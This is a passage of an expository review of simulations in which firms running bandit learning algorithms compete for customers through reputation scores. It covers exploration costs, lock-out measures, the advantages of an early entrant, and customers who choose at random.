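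The researchers therefore propose a measure, relative reputation, that ignores the size of the lead. Each algorithm runs without a competitor, and its relative reputation against another is the share of the 1,000 problems on which it has the higher reputation score after a given number of customers. On Uniform problems, the relative reputation of Thompson sampling against greedy starts below one half and later rises above it. Mansour and colleagues call the time below one half the exploration disadvantage period, and they call a problem family with such a period exploration-disadvantaged. Uniform and Heavy-Tail are exploration-disadvantaged, but Needle-in-Haystack is not.

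This explains the effect of the warm start. If competition opens during the disadvantage period, the exploring firm is behind on most problems when customers begin to choose. A warm start lets some or all of that period pass before competition opens. Relative reputation also correctly predicts the winner in the experiment with three options, where it favours greedy over epsilon-greedy.

The measure is limited as a forecast because it compares two firms that have served the same number of customers, which stops being true as soon as one pulls ahead. It can indicate which firm is likely to lead at the start, but the market share that firm ends up with depends on the competition itself. Mansour and colleagues also chose the measure after finding that average reputation did not explain their results, and they tested it on few further problems.

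### Which pairs of algorithms are equilibria

The market shares also show which choices are stable if both firms must pick one of the three algorithms.

| Warm start | Heavy-Tail | Uniform | Needle-in-Haystack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Both greedy | Both greedy, after a tie-break | Both Thompson sampling |
| 250 | Both Thompson sampling | Too close to call | Both Thompson sampling |
| 500 | Both Thompson sampling | Both Thompson sampling | Both Thompson sampling |

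On Uniform problems, greedy and epsilon-greedy each win half of the market against the other, so a firm with a greedy rival does equally well with either. Mansour and colleagues break this tie by assuming that the firm picks the simpler algorithm, greedy, because exploration requires costly infrastructure and training. They call greedy a weakly dominant strategy here, meaning that it does at least as well as the alternatives against any rival, but in a footnote they call it only an equilibrium strategy. The market shares fit the footnote better, because epsilon-greedy wins 59% against Thompson sampling and greedy wins 56%, although that gap is within the margin of error.

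With a warm start of 250 on Uniform problems, epsilon-greedy is the best choice for both firms in the joint manuscript's figures, by at most 0.03. In the 2019 figures, Thompson sampling is ahead by 0.01, but neither result is reliable.

In the theorems, both firms always choose greedy under HardMax, but in the simulations they do so only when exploring greatly reduces early performance and the warm start is short. Mansour and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the prior. A greedy firm makes each customer the best possible offer if it knows the true distribution of success rates, but not if it starts from a made-up belief. Unlike in the theorems, customers in the simulations can also see when a greedy firm is doing badly.

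The equilibria hold only for the three algorithms the firms could choose from. Theorem 4.10 showed that a firm can beat an exploring rival by exploring slightly less when customers see no results. The simulations did not include slightly modified versions of Thompson sampling, so one of these might win on Needle-in-Haystack problems too.

### What customers gain from the competition

The researchers measure customer welfare by market regret, ordinary regret summed over both firms' customers. Lower regret means customers did better.

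When two firms start together and both run greedy, customers do about as well as with a single greedy firm. Mansour and colleagues assume rather than derive that a monopolist would be greedy, since its customers have nowhere else to go and it has no reason to adopt a more complex algorithm. A single firm that ran Thompson sampling would serve customers better than either of these markets. Customers also do better when one firm has a head start, because that firm then has a reason to explore.

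One greedy firm and two gave similar results, which is surprising because two firms that learn separately are less likely to both get stuck on a bad option, and if only one is stuck, customers should move to the other. Adding firms left welfare the same or slightly lower, and the competition took longer to settle.

Mansour and colleagues do not explain this result. One possible reason is that customers choose a leader before the scores are reliable. After a warm start of 20, the score of a firm whose option succeeds 70% of the time has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so the highest of several scores depends a lot on luck. The leader then learns only from its own customers, and the market loses whatever the other firms learned from theirs.

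A greedy firm does the right thing for the individual customer. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022), a theoretical paper on platforms that learn while they compete for users, treats this outcome as a form of alignment with customers who care only about their own next reward. The best choice for such a customer leads to long-run regret, which falls on later customers. The paper's own model produces the same alignment when users are fully short-sighted.

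### How much depends on the design

The pattern did not change when the researchers tried other exploration shares for epsilon-greedy, other algorithms of each type and variants of the three problem families. Running the competition longer barely changed Thompson sampling's market share either. On Heavy-Tail problems with a warm start of 20, its share against greedy was 0.29 after 2,000 customers, 0.29 after 5,000 and 0.30 after 10,000. The more serious doubts concern the model's limits on what firms and customers can do.

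**The algorithms do not respond to the competition.** Besides the practical difficulties of deploying exploration, Mansour and colleagues note that nobody had studied algorithms that respond to a rival in this setting, and that it is unclear how an algorithm could maximize market share directly. They also expect real firms to consider competition only crudely when choosing an algorithm, so they report the results for every pair of algorithms, not only the equilibria.

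A firm that could react might stop exploring when its score approaches its rival's, but under HardMax it would have to stop before it lost its customers and its score froze. The model of Cao and colleagues, in which two platforms respond to each other, suggests that such reactions would change the results for customers as well as firms. In that model, replacing a short-sighted algorithm with one that plans ahead always benefits users under competition, but can harm them under a monopoly through too much niche content. The platforms may lose, because each can have a reason to invest in the better algorithm even though both would earn more if neither did.

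**Each option's success rate is fixed**, so a firm that has found the best option has nothing left to learn. Mansour and colleagues chose this because there are many ways to model a changing world, and researchers know much less about which algorithms are better in one. They see competition between established firms that must keep learning as a separate problem. Changing success rates could strengthen or weaken the lock-out result. A firm without customers would have increasingly outdated knowledge, making it harder to recover. But the leader would also have to keep experimenting, and a bad run could push its score below its rival's unchanged score.

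Firms in the model charge no prices and offer the same thing. This suits free services, but it means firms cannot pay customers to put up with experiments. The model also leaves out differences in taste, which, Mansour and colleagues mention, might let two firms specialise instead of competing for the same customers. In the simulations, every customer wants the same option, so a firm that falls behind has no group of customers for whom it is still the better choice.

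**Customers react to any difference in the scores.** Two firms that both succeed 50% of the time will typically have scores several hundredths apart, because the standard deviation of the difference between two averages of 100 rewards is 0.07. Under HardMax, all customers still choose the firm with the higher score. This noise is large compared with the gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between a greedy firm with the best option and a rival that is still exploring. Aridor and colleagues consider the noise in reputation scores small, which is true compared with the gap of 0.2 between a firm that has found the needle and one that has not. Chance therefore decides some of the close contests, and the loser gets no customers, just as if its product were much worse.

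## Measuring when the competition has effectively ended

Average market shares show which algorithm tends to win, but not how early the loser stops attracting customers. A firm that finishes with 10% of customers may have stopped attracting them after 200 rounds, or it may have kept winning a few back until the end. To measure when competition ends, Aridor and colleagues use the effective end of game (EoG), the last round in which a customer chose a different firm from the previous customer.

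Suppose ten customers choose firms 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2. The choice changes in rounds 2, 3 and 5, so the EoG is 5, and firm 2 serves everyone from then on. If all ten had chosen the same firm, the EoG would be 0.

The researchers interpret a low EoG as strong evidence of the death spiral, because it limits how much the loser can have learned. If 2,000 customers arrive and the EoG is 68, the loser has served at most 67 of them (3.4%) and none after the 68th.

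### How quickly the simulated markets settled

The table gives the EoG, out of 2,000 rounds, that Mansour and colleagues report for the contests in the previous section. Each cell has the average, with the median in brackets.

| Problem family | Warm start | Thompson sampling against greedy | Thompson sampling against epsilon-greedy | Greedy against epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-Tail | 20 | 68 (0) | 37 (0) | 340 (110) |
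| Heavy-Tail | 250 | 560 (8.5) | 430 (0) | 640 (393) |
| Heavy-Tail | 500 | 610 (86.5) | 540 (105) | 670 (425) |
| Uniform | 20 | 260 (0) | 230 (0) | 530 (101) |
| Uniform | 250 | 780 (676.5) | 830 (772) | 990 (1,058) |
| Uniform | 500 | 880 (897.5) | 980 (1,038) | 1,000 (1,059) |
| Needle-in-Haystack | 20 | 180 (30) | 150 (10) | 410 (8.5) |
| Needle-in-Haystack | 250 | 380 (0) | 460 (25) | 760 (666) |
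| Needle-in-Haystack | 500 | 550 (6.5) | 780 (705) | 740 (646) |

A median of 0 means that in at least half of the markets every customer chose the same firm. The warm start had already decided these markets, and the losing firm's algorithm received no more data after it. The word "spiral" describes these markets only loosely, because the losing firm had no customers from the start of the competition rather than losing them gradually.

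The averages can mislead because the markets fall into two groups, one that settles early and one that settles much later. When Thompson sampling meets greedy on Heavy-Tail problems after a warm start of 250, the competition effectively ends after 560 rounds on average, but the median is 8.5. Half of the markets settled within about eight rounds, so the other half must have taken more than 1,100 rounds on average.

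The medians are unstable for the same reason. For greedy against epsilon-greedy on Heavy-Tail problems with a warm start of 250, the 2019 paper reports 790 (762) and the joint manuscript reports 640 (393), although the market shares they report nearly agree. Neither paper gives margins of error for the EoG.

Mansour and colleagues conclude that EoG values tend to be much smaller than the length of the competition. This is clearly true after a warm start of 20, when the averages range from 37 to 530 out of 2,000, but after a warm start of 500 they range from 540 to 1,000, up to half of the competition. In the group's longer contest, with three options and 5,000 customers, the averages after a warm start of 250 or 500 are between 2,400 and 2,700. The medians are between about 2,500 and 3,000, so many of these markets were still contested well past the midpoint.

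Mansour and colleagues conjecture that a longer warm start delays the end of the competition because it mostly helps the better algorithm, which learns more from the extra customers. In their view, the competition typically ends when the better algorithm loses, so helping it only postpones its loss. The market shares do not support this for Heavy-Tail problems, where Thompson sampling wins about three-quarters of the customers against greedy after either of the longer warm starts. In most of those markets, the worse algorithm loses.

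The conjecture also leaves out a simpler explanation, based on the scores. If a firm's option succeeds 70% of the time, the standard deviation of its score falls from about 0.10 after a warm start of 20 to about 0.05 once the score covers 100 customers. That means a longer warm start tends to leave the two scores closer together, so the leader needs only a small run of bad luck to fall to its rival's level. The same reasoning may explain why greedy against epsilon-greedy is the slowest contest in all but one row of the table. The two algorithms follow the same rule in 95% of rounds, so neither can easily get far ahead.

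When all firms run greedy and start together, the average EoG rises as more firms join. Mansour and colleagues found this surprising, because with more firms, one of them should be more likely to get lucky and take over the market. But with more firms, the top starting scores also tend to be closer together. If the starting scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.10, the top two scores are about 0.11 apart on average with two firms, but only 0.07 apart with five. The leader also has more challengers to outlast, and a change between any two firms resets the EoG.

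### Lock-out without any gap in learning

The EoG gives the date of the last change but not the winner or the reason. Under HardMax, a firm can lose permanently even when neither firm has anything to learn, because its reputation score stops changing once its customers leave.

The papers do not state how strong this effect is. The leader can lose its place only by falling below the frozen score, so the lower of the two scores can never rise. Each time the lead properly changes, the next change requires the leader's score to fall lower than the last change did.

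Suppose two firms give every customer the same option, which succeeds 70% of the time. After a warm start of 20 customers each, one firm has had 16 successes and the other 11, so their scores are 0.80 and 0.55. All new customers then go to the first firm, even though the products are identical. The first firm's score soon settles near 0.70, and once it covers 100 customers, the chance that it is at 0.55 or lower at any given moment is about one in a thousand. Such dips come in clusters, so by a rough calculation more than 10,000 customers would pass before the second firm got another chance. In about 21% of such pairs, at least one firm starts this badly, with 11 or fewer successes in its first 20 customers.

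Customer reviews can produce a milder version of the same effect. *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (Baek, Dinev and Lykouris, 2024) studies a single product of fixed average quality whose customers read only the first few reviews. If the platform shows the newest reviews first, a bad review stays at the top longer than a good one because it puts off buyers who would have written the next review.

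Suppose customers read only the newest review, each buyer leaves a review, and 80% of reviews are good. A customer has a 50% chance of buying after a good review and a 10% chance after a bad one. A good review then stays on top for 2 customers on average, and a bad one for 10, so about 56% of customers see a bad review even though only 20% of reviews are bad. About 28% of customers buy, compared with 42% if each customer saw a random review. Baek and colleagues proved that newest-first ordering always earns less than random ordering, except in degenerate cases, and that there is no limit to how many times more random ordering can earn.

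In their model, a bad review eventually disappears because some customers buy anyway. In the extreme case, HardMax, nobody buys after a bad review, so the first one stays forever.

A control in which both firms know the best option from the start and give it to everyone would separate this effect from the data feedback loop, because any lock-out would then come from chance and frozen scores. Mansour and colleagues did not run this control. Their closest experiment examines an early entrant's head start and separates the value of its data from the value of its reputation.

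A simplified case suggests what the control might show. Suppose each firm's score is just its latest customer's rating, on a very fine scale, and both firms' ratings come from the same distribution. The lead then changes only after a rating lower than every earlier one. The lowest of 2,000 ratings is equally likely to come in any round, so the last change would fall around round 1,000 on average. Scores that average 100 rewards move more slowly, and the lead would tend to change several times in quick succession. If both firms begin with at least 100 customers, the last change should still come about halfway through or somewhat later.

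By that standard, the averages of 880 to 1,000 on Uniform problems after a warm start of 500 customers are weak evidence for a death spiral, because two equally good firms might take about as long to settle. The same is true of the contest with three options and a long warm start. The averages of 37 and 68 on Heavy-Tail problems are much too low to explain this way, but they come from warm starts of only 20 customers. Such short warm starts make lock-out by bad luck more common, so a fair baseline would need to use them too.

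Even a very low EoG does not guarantee that the competition has ended permanently. If the leader's option sometimes fails, a long enough competition will contain a run of failures that brings the option's score down to any given positive level. In the example above, however, a rival frozen at 0.45 instead of 0.55 would have to wait for tens of millions of customers, which amounts to lock-out for any real firm. The EoG also covers only the simulated rounds, so a market whose last change came in round 1,900 of 2,000 has probably not settled.

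### When some customers choose at random

The EoG doesn't measure when the competition effectively ended if some customers choose a firm by coin toss. If 10% of them do, one customer in twenty still goes to the trailing firm, and each of those choices counts as a change. The last change then comes, on average, about 18 rounds before the final customer. In a competition for 2,000 customers, the EoG is therefore about 1,982, whether the leader took over in round 1 or round 1,500.

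If customers divided evenly between the firms at random, the last change would come one round before the end on average, for an EoG of 1,999. That is 17 rounds later than under near-total dominance. Under HardMax, a single stray customer can distort the measure in a similar way. A firm that serves everyone except customer 1,999 has an EoG of 2,000.

### How far market shares vary between runs

The variance of the final market share does not have this problem. If a firm's share averages p across many simulated markets, the variance is at most p(1 − p), which it reaches only if the firm gets either every customer or none in each market. The closer the variance is to this maximum, the closer the competition is to all or nothing.

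When Thompson sampling competes against greedy on Heavy-Tail problems with a warm start of 20, the average share is 0.29 and the variance under HardMax is 0.20, close to the maximum of 0.206 for that average. This is consistent with the very low EoG for the same contest.

With 10% of customers choosing at random, each firm's share lies between about 0.05 and 0.95, so the maximum variance falls to (0.95 − p)(p − 0.05), where p is the average share. The variance for Thompson sampling against greedy falls from 0.15 after 2,000 customers to 0.056 after 5,000 and 0.026 after 10,000. The maximum also falls because the average share changes, so the table gives each variance as a percentage of its own maximum, calculated from the rounded figures in the joint manuscript.

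| Heavy-Tail contest, warm start 20 | Customers | HardMax | HardMax with 10% random customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling against greedy | 2,000 | 97% | 76% |
| | 5,000 | 97% | 32% |
| | 10,000 | 100% | 19% |
| Thompson sampling against epsilon-greedy | 2,000 | 94% | 75% |
| | 5,000 | 97% | 47% |
| | 10,000 | 95% | 39% |
| Greedy against epsilon-greedy | 2,000 | 77% | 52% |
| | 5,000 | 81% | 49% |
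| | 10,000 | 83% | 54% |

Under HardMax, a longer competition does not make the result any less all or nothing. With random customers, contests involving Thompson sampling become much less all or nothing over time, because a firm that has fallen behind keeps learning and often recovers. The contest between greedy and epsilon-greedy stays at about half of the maximum even after 10,000 customers, because neither algorithm learns well enough from a few customers to reverse an early result reliably.

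The variance cannot date the end of a competition, and nobody can calculate it for a single real market, which happens only once. It also mixes the effect of luck with differences between markets. Each of the 1,000 simulated markets has its own set of success rates, so the variance would be high even without luck if greedy always won on some sets and Thompson sampling always won on others. To measure how much early luck matters, the researchers would have to run each set many times with fresh random rewards.

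### Concentration and recent share

Economists usually describe the outcome of competition by market concentration. In a model by Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010), for example, firms get better with experience but can also forget, and long-run concentration ranges from moderate leadership to absolute dominance. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the firms' squared market shares. For two firms, it runs from 0.5 when they split the market evenly to 1 when one has the whole market.

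Both simulation papers set aside this index and the Lerner index, which measures how far prices exceed costs. The firms charge no prices, and their market shares are a result of the model, which is a good reason not to use this index to measure how intense competition is. The index is still suitable for measuring the outcome of competition, since market shares are part of that outcome.

For two firms, the index also adds little to the variance. If one firm's share has average p and variance V, the average index across markets is

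1 − 2p(1 − p) + 2V.

The index is about 0.99 for Thompson sampling against greedy under HardMax. It would be 0.59 if every market had divided 29 to 71. Unlike the variance, the index can be calculated for a single market and for any number of firms.

But a firm's share of all customers served so far doesn't show the order in which they came. In the invented histories below, the last column shows the share of the latest 200 customers who went to the firm then in the lead.

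| Choices of 2,000 customers | EoG | Concentration index | Leader's share of last 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All choose firm 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| All but customer 1,999 choose firm 1 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 99.5% |
| First 1,000 choose firm 1, the rest firm 2 | 1,001 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Each chooses firm 1 with a chance of 95% | about 1,982 | about 0.91 | about 95% |
| Customers alternate between the firms | 2,000 | 0.50 | 50% |

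The concentration index cannot distinguish the market that firm 2 took over completely from the one that alternates to the end. Under the EoG, one stray customer is enough for the contest to count as still open. Only the recent share distinguishes lock-out from an open contest in all five cases.

Where some customers choose at random, a threshold on the recent share could therefore replace the EoG. The end could be the first round after which the same firm always has at least 85% of the latest 200 customers. If 10% of customers choose at random and the rest choose the leader, the leader can expect 190 of the 200, with a standard deviation of about 3, so chance alone would almost never take it below the threshold of 170. In an evenly divided market, each firm would have about 100.

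The threshold is somewhat imprecise. In the third history it puts the end at round 1,170 instead of 1,001, and it cannot identify an end before 170 customers have arrived. The cut-off is also arbitrary and has to suit the market. Where a large share of customers choose at random, or where they react gradually as under SoftMax, even a clear leader may never reach 85%.

### Comparing with a market that lacks the loop

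None of these measures identifies the cause of a lock-out, since a firm can dominate simply because its product is better. Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta (2007), in *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*, face the same difficulty with video game consoles. A console with more owners attracts more games, which attract more owners, so the market may "tip" towards one console. But consoles also differ in price and quality, so one might have led anyway.

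They measure tipping as the difference between the market concentration their model predicts and the concentration it predicts when the feedback between owners and games is reduced or removed. Using data from the 32/64-bit generation of consoles, they find that the feedback raises the leading console's share of all consoles sold after 25 periods by at least 23 percentage points. This result depends on the model, especially on how far ahead buyers look. The market tips when buyers discount the future by 10% a month, but not when they discount it more heavily.

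The same comparison would suit competing bandit algorithms, and would be easier there because the researchers control the whole market. In one version, each firm would choose its options and earn its reputation as before, but its algorithm would also receive the results of the rival's customers, so losing customers to the rival would not reduce its data. Comparing concentration in this version and the original would show how much the data feedback loop contributes. The comparison with two firms that already know the best option would show how much concentration comes from frozen scores alone.

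Lucier and colleagues study lock-out from the customers' side, in the market where people pay to check a firm before buying. They call a firm lost if, given the feedback so far, even the customer who would value it most does not find it worth checking. As with the caterer, beliefs about a lost firm never change again, so researchers can count it as lost without waiting for the simulation to end. Lucier and colleagues proved that every firm ends up either lost or "learned", meaning that customers' beliefs about it converge to the truth.

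They then divide losses into correct and incorrect ones. A loss is correct if customers who knew the firm's true pass rates would also ignore it. In simulations with 15 firms and 5,000 customers, most losses were incorrect in every setting where firms were lost, usually because of a run of failed checks early on. A similar test for the two-firm model would compare the option that each firm would give its next customer, and count a lock-out as incorrect if the loser's option was at least as good. This test would miss a firm that was behind only because it had not finished learning, so it would also need an estimate of what the loser's algorithm would have found with more customers.

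Lucier and colleagues also found that short runs can mislead. With detailed feedback, fewer firms were lost after 5,000 customers when customers made three checks per firm than when they made five. After 20,000 customers the reverse was true, because some firms that had survived the shorter run were still at risk. An EoG measured over 2,000 rounds could likewise be wrong about which contests settle first.

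## Simulations with an early entrant or with customers who choose at random

In the simulations so far, both firms start together and every customer follows the reputation scores, so customers can leave a firm as soon as its experiments go badly. Mansour and colleagues also simulated two markets in which some customers stay even then. In one, a firm serves customers alone before its rival arrives, and in the other, some customers choose a firm at random. Both changes make exploring more attractive, though a head start protects only the firm that has it.

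### What a head start is worth

The firm that starts early is the incumbent, and its rival is the entrant. In the main experiment, on Heavy-Tail problems, the incumbent serves 200 customers alone. Each firm also has the usual warm start of 20 customers, so the incumbent has learned from 220 customers and the entrant from 20 when they start competing for the next 2,000. Customers follow HardMax. The table shows the entrant's average share of those 2,000 customers, with a margin of error of up to 3 percentage points.

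| Entrant's algorithm | Against a Thompson sampling incumbent | Against an epsilon-greedy incumbent | Against a greedy incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.3% | 8.3% | 17% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 4.5% | 25% | 23% |
| Greedy | 12% | 36% | 30% |

The entrant does best with the greedy algorithm, whichever algorithm the incumbent runs. If both firms run Thompson sampling, the entrant gets about six customers out of 2,000. The entrant has to make its early trials just before customers compare the firms, while the incumbent made its own long before.

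The incumbent does best with Thompson sampling, again whichever algorithm its rival uses. Against a greedy entrant, it keeps 88% of the market with Thompson sampling and 70% with greedy. But when the firms start at the same time, greedy is the better choice against a greedy rival.

The pattern on the other two problem families is similar but weaker. With a head start of 200, a Thompson sampling incumbent holds the best of the three entrants to 17% on Needle-in-Haystack problems and 25% on Uniform problems. The best entrant on Needle-in-Haystack also runs Thompson sampling, because exploring does little harm there. On Uniform, greedy and epsilon-greedy entrants do about equally well.

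### Why the incumbent explores

While the incumbent is alone, its customers have nowhere else to go, so it loses none of them after a bad trial. It only has to care about how good its product will be when the rival arrives. This is the ordinary bandit problem, for which Thompson sampling is the best of the three algorithms.

In addition, the reputation score covers only the last 100 customers, so an incumbent that has served 220 enters the competition with a score that excludes its first 120, when it was exploring most. With a head start of only 50, the incumbent has served 70 customers, so its score still includes every early trial.

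The results for different head starts fit this explanation. The table gives the share of a greedy entrant on Heavy-Tail problems.

| Incumbent's head start | Against a greedy incumbent | Against a Thompson sampling incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 69% |
| 50 customers | 33% | 39% |
| 200 customers | 30% | 12% |
| 300 customers | 29% | 10% |
| 500 customers | 30% | 9% |

With a head start of 50 customers, the incumbent is still better off with greedy, which leaves the entrant 33% instead of the 39% it gets under Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling becomes the better choice at a head start somewhere between 50 and 200 customers. A greedy incumbent gains almost nothing from a head start longer than 50, probably because it has already settled on an option and further customers only confirm that choice.

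Mansour and colleagues read these results as another inverted U. A permanent monopolist faces the least competition, followed by an incumbent that expects a rival, two firms that start together, and a late entrant. On Heavy-Tail and Uniform problems, only the incumbent has a strong reason to explore. As before, Mansour and colleagues assume the monopolist's end of the curve.

The incumbent in these simulations also uses the same algorithm throughout. An incumbent that ran Thompson sampling while alone and switched to greedy when the rival arrived would keep what it had learned and stop experimenting just as customers began to compare the two firms. This might leave the entrant with an even smaller share of the market, but the simulations did not test it.

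### Why customers do best in this market

Among the market structures that Mansour and colleagues compared, customers do best when one firm has a head start. Total regret is then close to what it would be if a single firm ran Thompson sampling for everyone, and most customers are in nearly that situation. On Heavy-Tail problems, 88% of them choose the incumbent, which runs Thompson sampling and has already made the trials that add most to regret.

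The first 200 customers bear the losses from those trials because they have no alternative to the incumbent. The comparison includes these losses, so later customers gain more than the first 200 lose.

The ranking assumes that two firms starting together would both use greedy algorithms, which is wrong for Needle-in-Haystack problems and for long warm starts. In those cases, at least one firm explores even when neither has a head start.

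### Separating data from reputation

An incumbent enters the competition with more data than its rival and usually a better reputation. Two further experiments each remove one of these advantages.

- In the data-only run, the incumbent's algorithm keeps what it learned while alone, but its reputation score ignores those customers.
- In the reputation-only run, the score still counts those customers, but the algorithm forgets what it learned from them.

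The table gives the entrant's share on Heavy-Tail problems with a head start of 200. The column for firms that start together uses the results for a warm start of 20.

| Entrant against incumbent | Start together | Reputation only | Data only | Full head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy against Thompson sampling | 69% | 34% | 15% | 12% |
| Greedy against greedy | 50% | 33% | 33% | 30% |
| Thompson sampling against Thompson sampling | 50% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
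| Thompson sampling against greedy | 31% | 21% | 18% | 17% |

Mansour and colleagues measure each advantage by how many percentage points it adds to the incumbent's share, compared with when both firms start together. For a Thompson sampling incumbent with a greedy rival, the data add 54 points and the reputation adds 35. The full head start adds 57, far less than the sum, so the two advantages largely overlap.

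They overlap partly because the data-only run still lets data affect reputation. Customers see a firm's score, not its data. In this run the score starts from the 20 warm-start customers, who were served by an algorithm with 200 customers' worth of experience, so the incumbent usually looks better than the entrant from the first round.

A lead in reputation also turns into a lead in data. In the reputation-only run, both algorithms have equally little information when the warm start begins, but customers go to the firm with the higher score. The incumbent relearns what it lost by serving customers the entrant needed to learn from. If the incumbent runs Thompson sampling, it also has to repeat its trials while customers can leave, which explains why a greedy entrant gets 34% in this run and only 15% in the other.

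So an entrant can lose most of the market even if it starts out knowing as much as the incumbent. But against an incumbent that explores, as it would choose to after a long head start, data are the larger obstacle. Removing the reputation that the incumbent earned before the entrant arrived raises a greedy entrant's share only from 12% to 15%, while removing the incumbent's data raises it to 34%, half of what the entrant would win if the firms started together.

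A longer head start increases the incumbent's data advantage more than its reputation advantage. When both firms run Thompson sampling on Needle-in-Haystack problems, extending the head start from 200 to 500 customers cuts the entrant's share from 25% to 10% in the data-only run, but only from 35% to 29% in the reputation-only run. The reputation score covers 100 customers however long the incumbent has been in business.

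A better algorithm can overcome a lead in reputation when exploring sacrifices little reward. On Needle-in-Haystack problems, a Thompson sampling entrant wins 52% of the market against a greedy incumbent whose only advantage is its reputation. When the incumbent has its full head start, the entrant's share falls to 41%.

### How a small lead grows

Aridor and colleagues conclude that competition turns even a small data advantage into a large difference in market share. This supports their reply to the argument that data bring diminishing returns. For example, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) found in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* that a retailer's demand forecasts for a product improve by less and less as the product's sales history grows.

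Diminishing returns don't prevent amplification, because under HardMax the size of the lead has no effect on how many customers it wins. Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, gives a formula for the value of n observations to a firm that predicts something about its customers:

V = S · σ² / (1 + (1/n) · (1/S − 1)).

Here σ² is how much the predicted quantity varies, and S is the share of that variation that the available information could explain. If S is one half, 2,000 observations are worth less than half a per cent more than 200. If customers could see that difference and all chose the better firm, the firm with 2,000 observations would win them all.

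The evidence for amplification is strongest for short head starts. When both firms are greedy, serving 50 customers alone raises the incumbent's share of the next 2,000 from 50% to 67%, a gain of about 340 customers. But that experiment combines the effects of data and reputation, and the data-only runs used head starts of 200 and 500. An incumbent with data from 220 customers has eleven times as much as an entrant with data from 20, though this lead is small compared with the 2,000 customers still to come. The data-only runs therefore show that a lead in data can be decisive, but not how small a lead is enough.

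In Rizzi's model, once the technology is mature, an entrant with a better algorithm can compete without matching the incumbent's data. In the simulations, switching from greedy to Thompson sampling raises an entrant's share against a greedy incumbent from 33% to 41% on Needle-in-Haystack problems, but cuts it from 30% to 17% on Heavy-Tail problems. "Better" has a different meaning in the two models. In Rizzi's, better technology improves predictions at any amount of data, while Thompson sampling often does worse at first and better later, and an entrant under HardMax may not last long enough to benefit.

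A head start can also matter less for reasons outside the bandit model. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) shows theoretically that a new company with no safety constraint can match a large incumbent that has one, using a vanishing fraction of the incumbent's data. This is because the constraint makes each additional data point less useful to the incumbent. In the experiments of *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), where providers compete for users by training classifiers on standard datasets, the provider that moved last had an average advantage of 3.6%.

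### When 10% of customers toss a coin

The second way to protect a firm that explores is to give it customers who ignore reputation. In these simulations, both firms again start at the same time, each after a warm start of 20, and 10% of customers choose between them at random. The table gives the average share of a firm that runs Thompson sampling against a greedy rival.

| Customers | Heavy-Tail, HardMax | Heavy-Tail, 10% random | Uniform, 10% random | Needle-in-Haystack, 10% random |
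|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

In the Heavy-Tail contest under HardMax, Thompson sampling never overtakes greedy. When some customers choose at random, it does so between 2,000 and 5,000 customers, and its share has already risen to 0.43 at 2,000. If the random customers only split evenly between the firms, without helping Thompson sampling recover, that share would be about 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.29, or 0.31.

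These averages understate Thompson sampling's recovery because they include its bad start. Its share was 0.66 after 5,000 customers and 0.76 after 10,000, so it won about 86% of the last 5,000, out of a possible 95%.

The trailing firm takes thousands of rounds to recover because both its product and its reputation have to improve. It needs 100 new customers to clear every early result from its score. If it attracts one customer in twenty, that takes about 2,000 rounds, the full length of the standard simulation.

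On Uniform problems, where the options differ less, Thompson sampling takes the lead between 5,000 and 10,000 customers, and even then has only 54% of the market overall. Epsilon-greedy benefits less than Thompson sampling. On Heavy-Tail problems, it still trails greedy after 10,000 customers, with 48% of the market.

Mansour and colleagues describe the coin-tossers as a warm start spread over the whole competition. In their account, the outcome depends on the expected number of coin-tossers, which is their share of all customers multiplied by the length of the competition. A share of 10% gives 200 coin-tossers among 2,000 customers and 1,000 among 10,000. Thompson sampling becomes the best choice for both firms only if this number is large enough.

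The published tables test this rule only by varying the length of the competition, with the share fixed at 10%. The rule is plausible if the leader has stopped improving, as a greedy firm often has, because the trailing firm then needs a fixed number of customers, however long they take to arrive. If the leader is still learning, a smaller share of random customers also gives it more time to extend its lead. Theorem 4.8 allows for this, and its guaranteed wait can much more than double when that share halves.

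The result also assumes that customers who ignore quality divide evenly between the firms. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026), which models competing platforms, customers have fixed preferences and sometimes follow them regardless of quality, often by defaulting to the familiar platform. If 10% of customers ignore quality and four in five of these stay with the incumbent out of habit, the entrant gets 2% of all customers instead of 5%, and needs about 5,000 rounds instead of 2,000 to replace its early results.

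### Better learning and a closed market

Customers who choose at random supply data to both firms, including the one that is behind, whereas only the incumbent gets data from customers who arrive during its head start. With that head start, the incumbent adopts a better algorithm, customers are better off, and the entrant's share falls. Mansour and colleagues attribute both the gain to customers and the barrier to entry to the same data feedback loop.

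The model's assumptions make it easier for the benefit to outweigh the barrier. The entrant has the same ten options as the incumbent, so customers lose no product that only the entrant could have offered. A real incumbent might also raise prices or cut quality once the entrant has no customers, but the incumbent in the model does neither.

The benefit also depends on the length of the head start, which the researchers chose. On Heavy-Tail problems, an incumbent with a head start of 50 customers does best to stay greedy against a greedy entrant. The head start still cuts the entrant's share from 50% to 33%, but it does not lead the incumbent to adopt a better algorithm.

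## Economic models where firms also set prices, invest or share data

In the bandit models, a firm's only decision is which algorithm to run. Economists have studied the same feedback loop in models where firms can also cut prices, invest in quality, and buy or share data. In these models, whether the leader still locks out its rival depends mostly on whether more data eventually stops improving the product and whether a firm can pay customers to accept a worse product for a while.

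### Costs that fall with sales

The older version of the loop works through production costs. An aircraft maker builds each plane more cheaply as it gains experience, which economists call learning by doing. A firm that sells more now can therefore undercut its rival later and sell more again.

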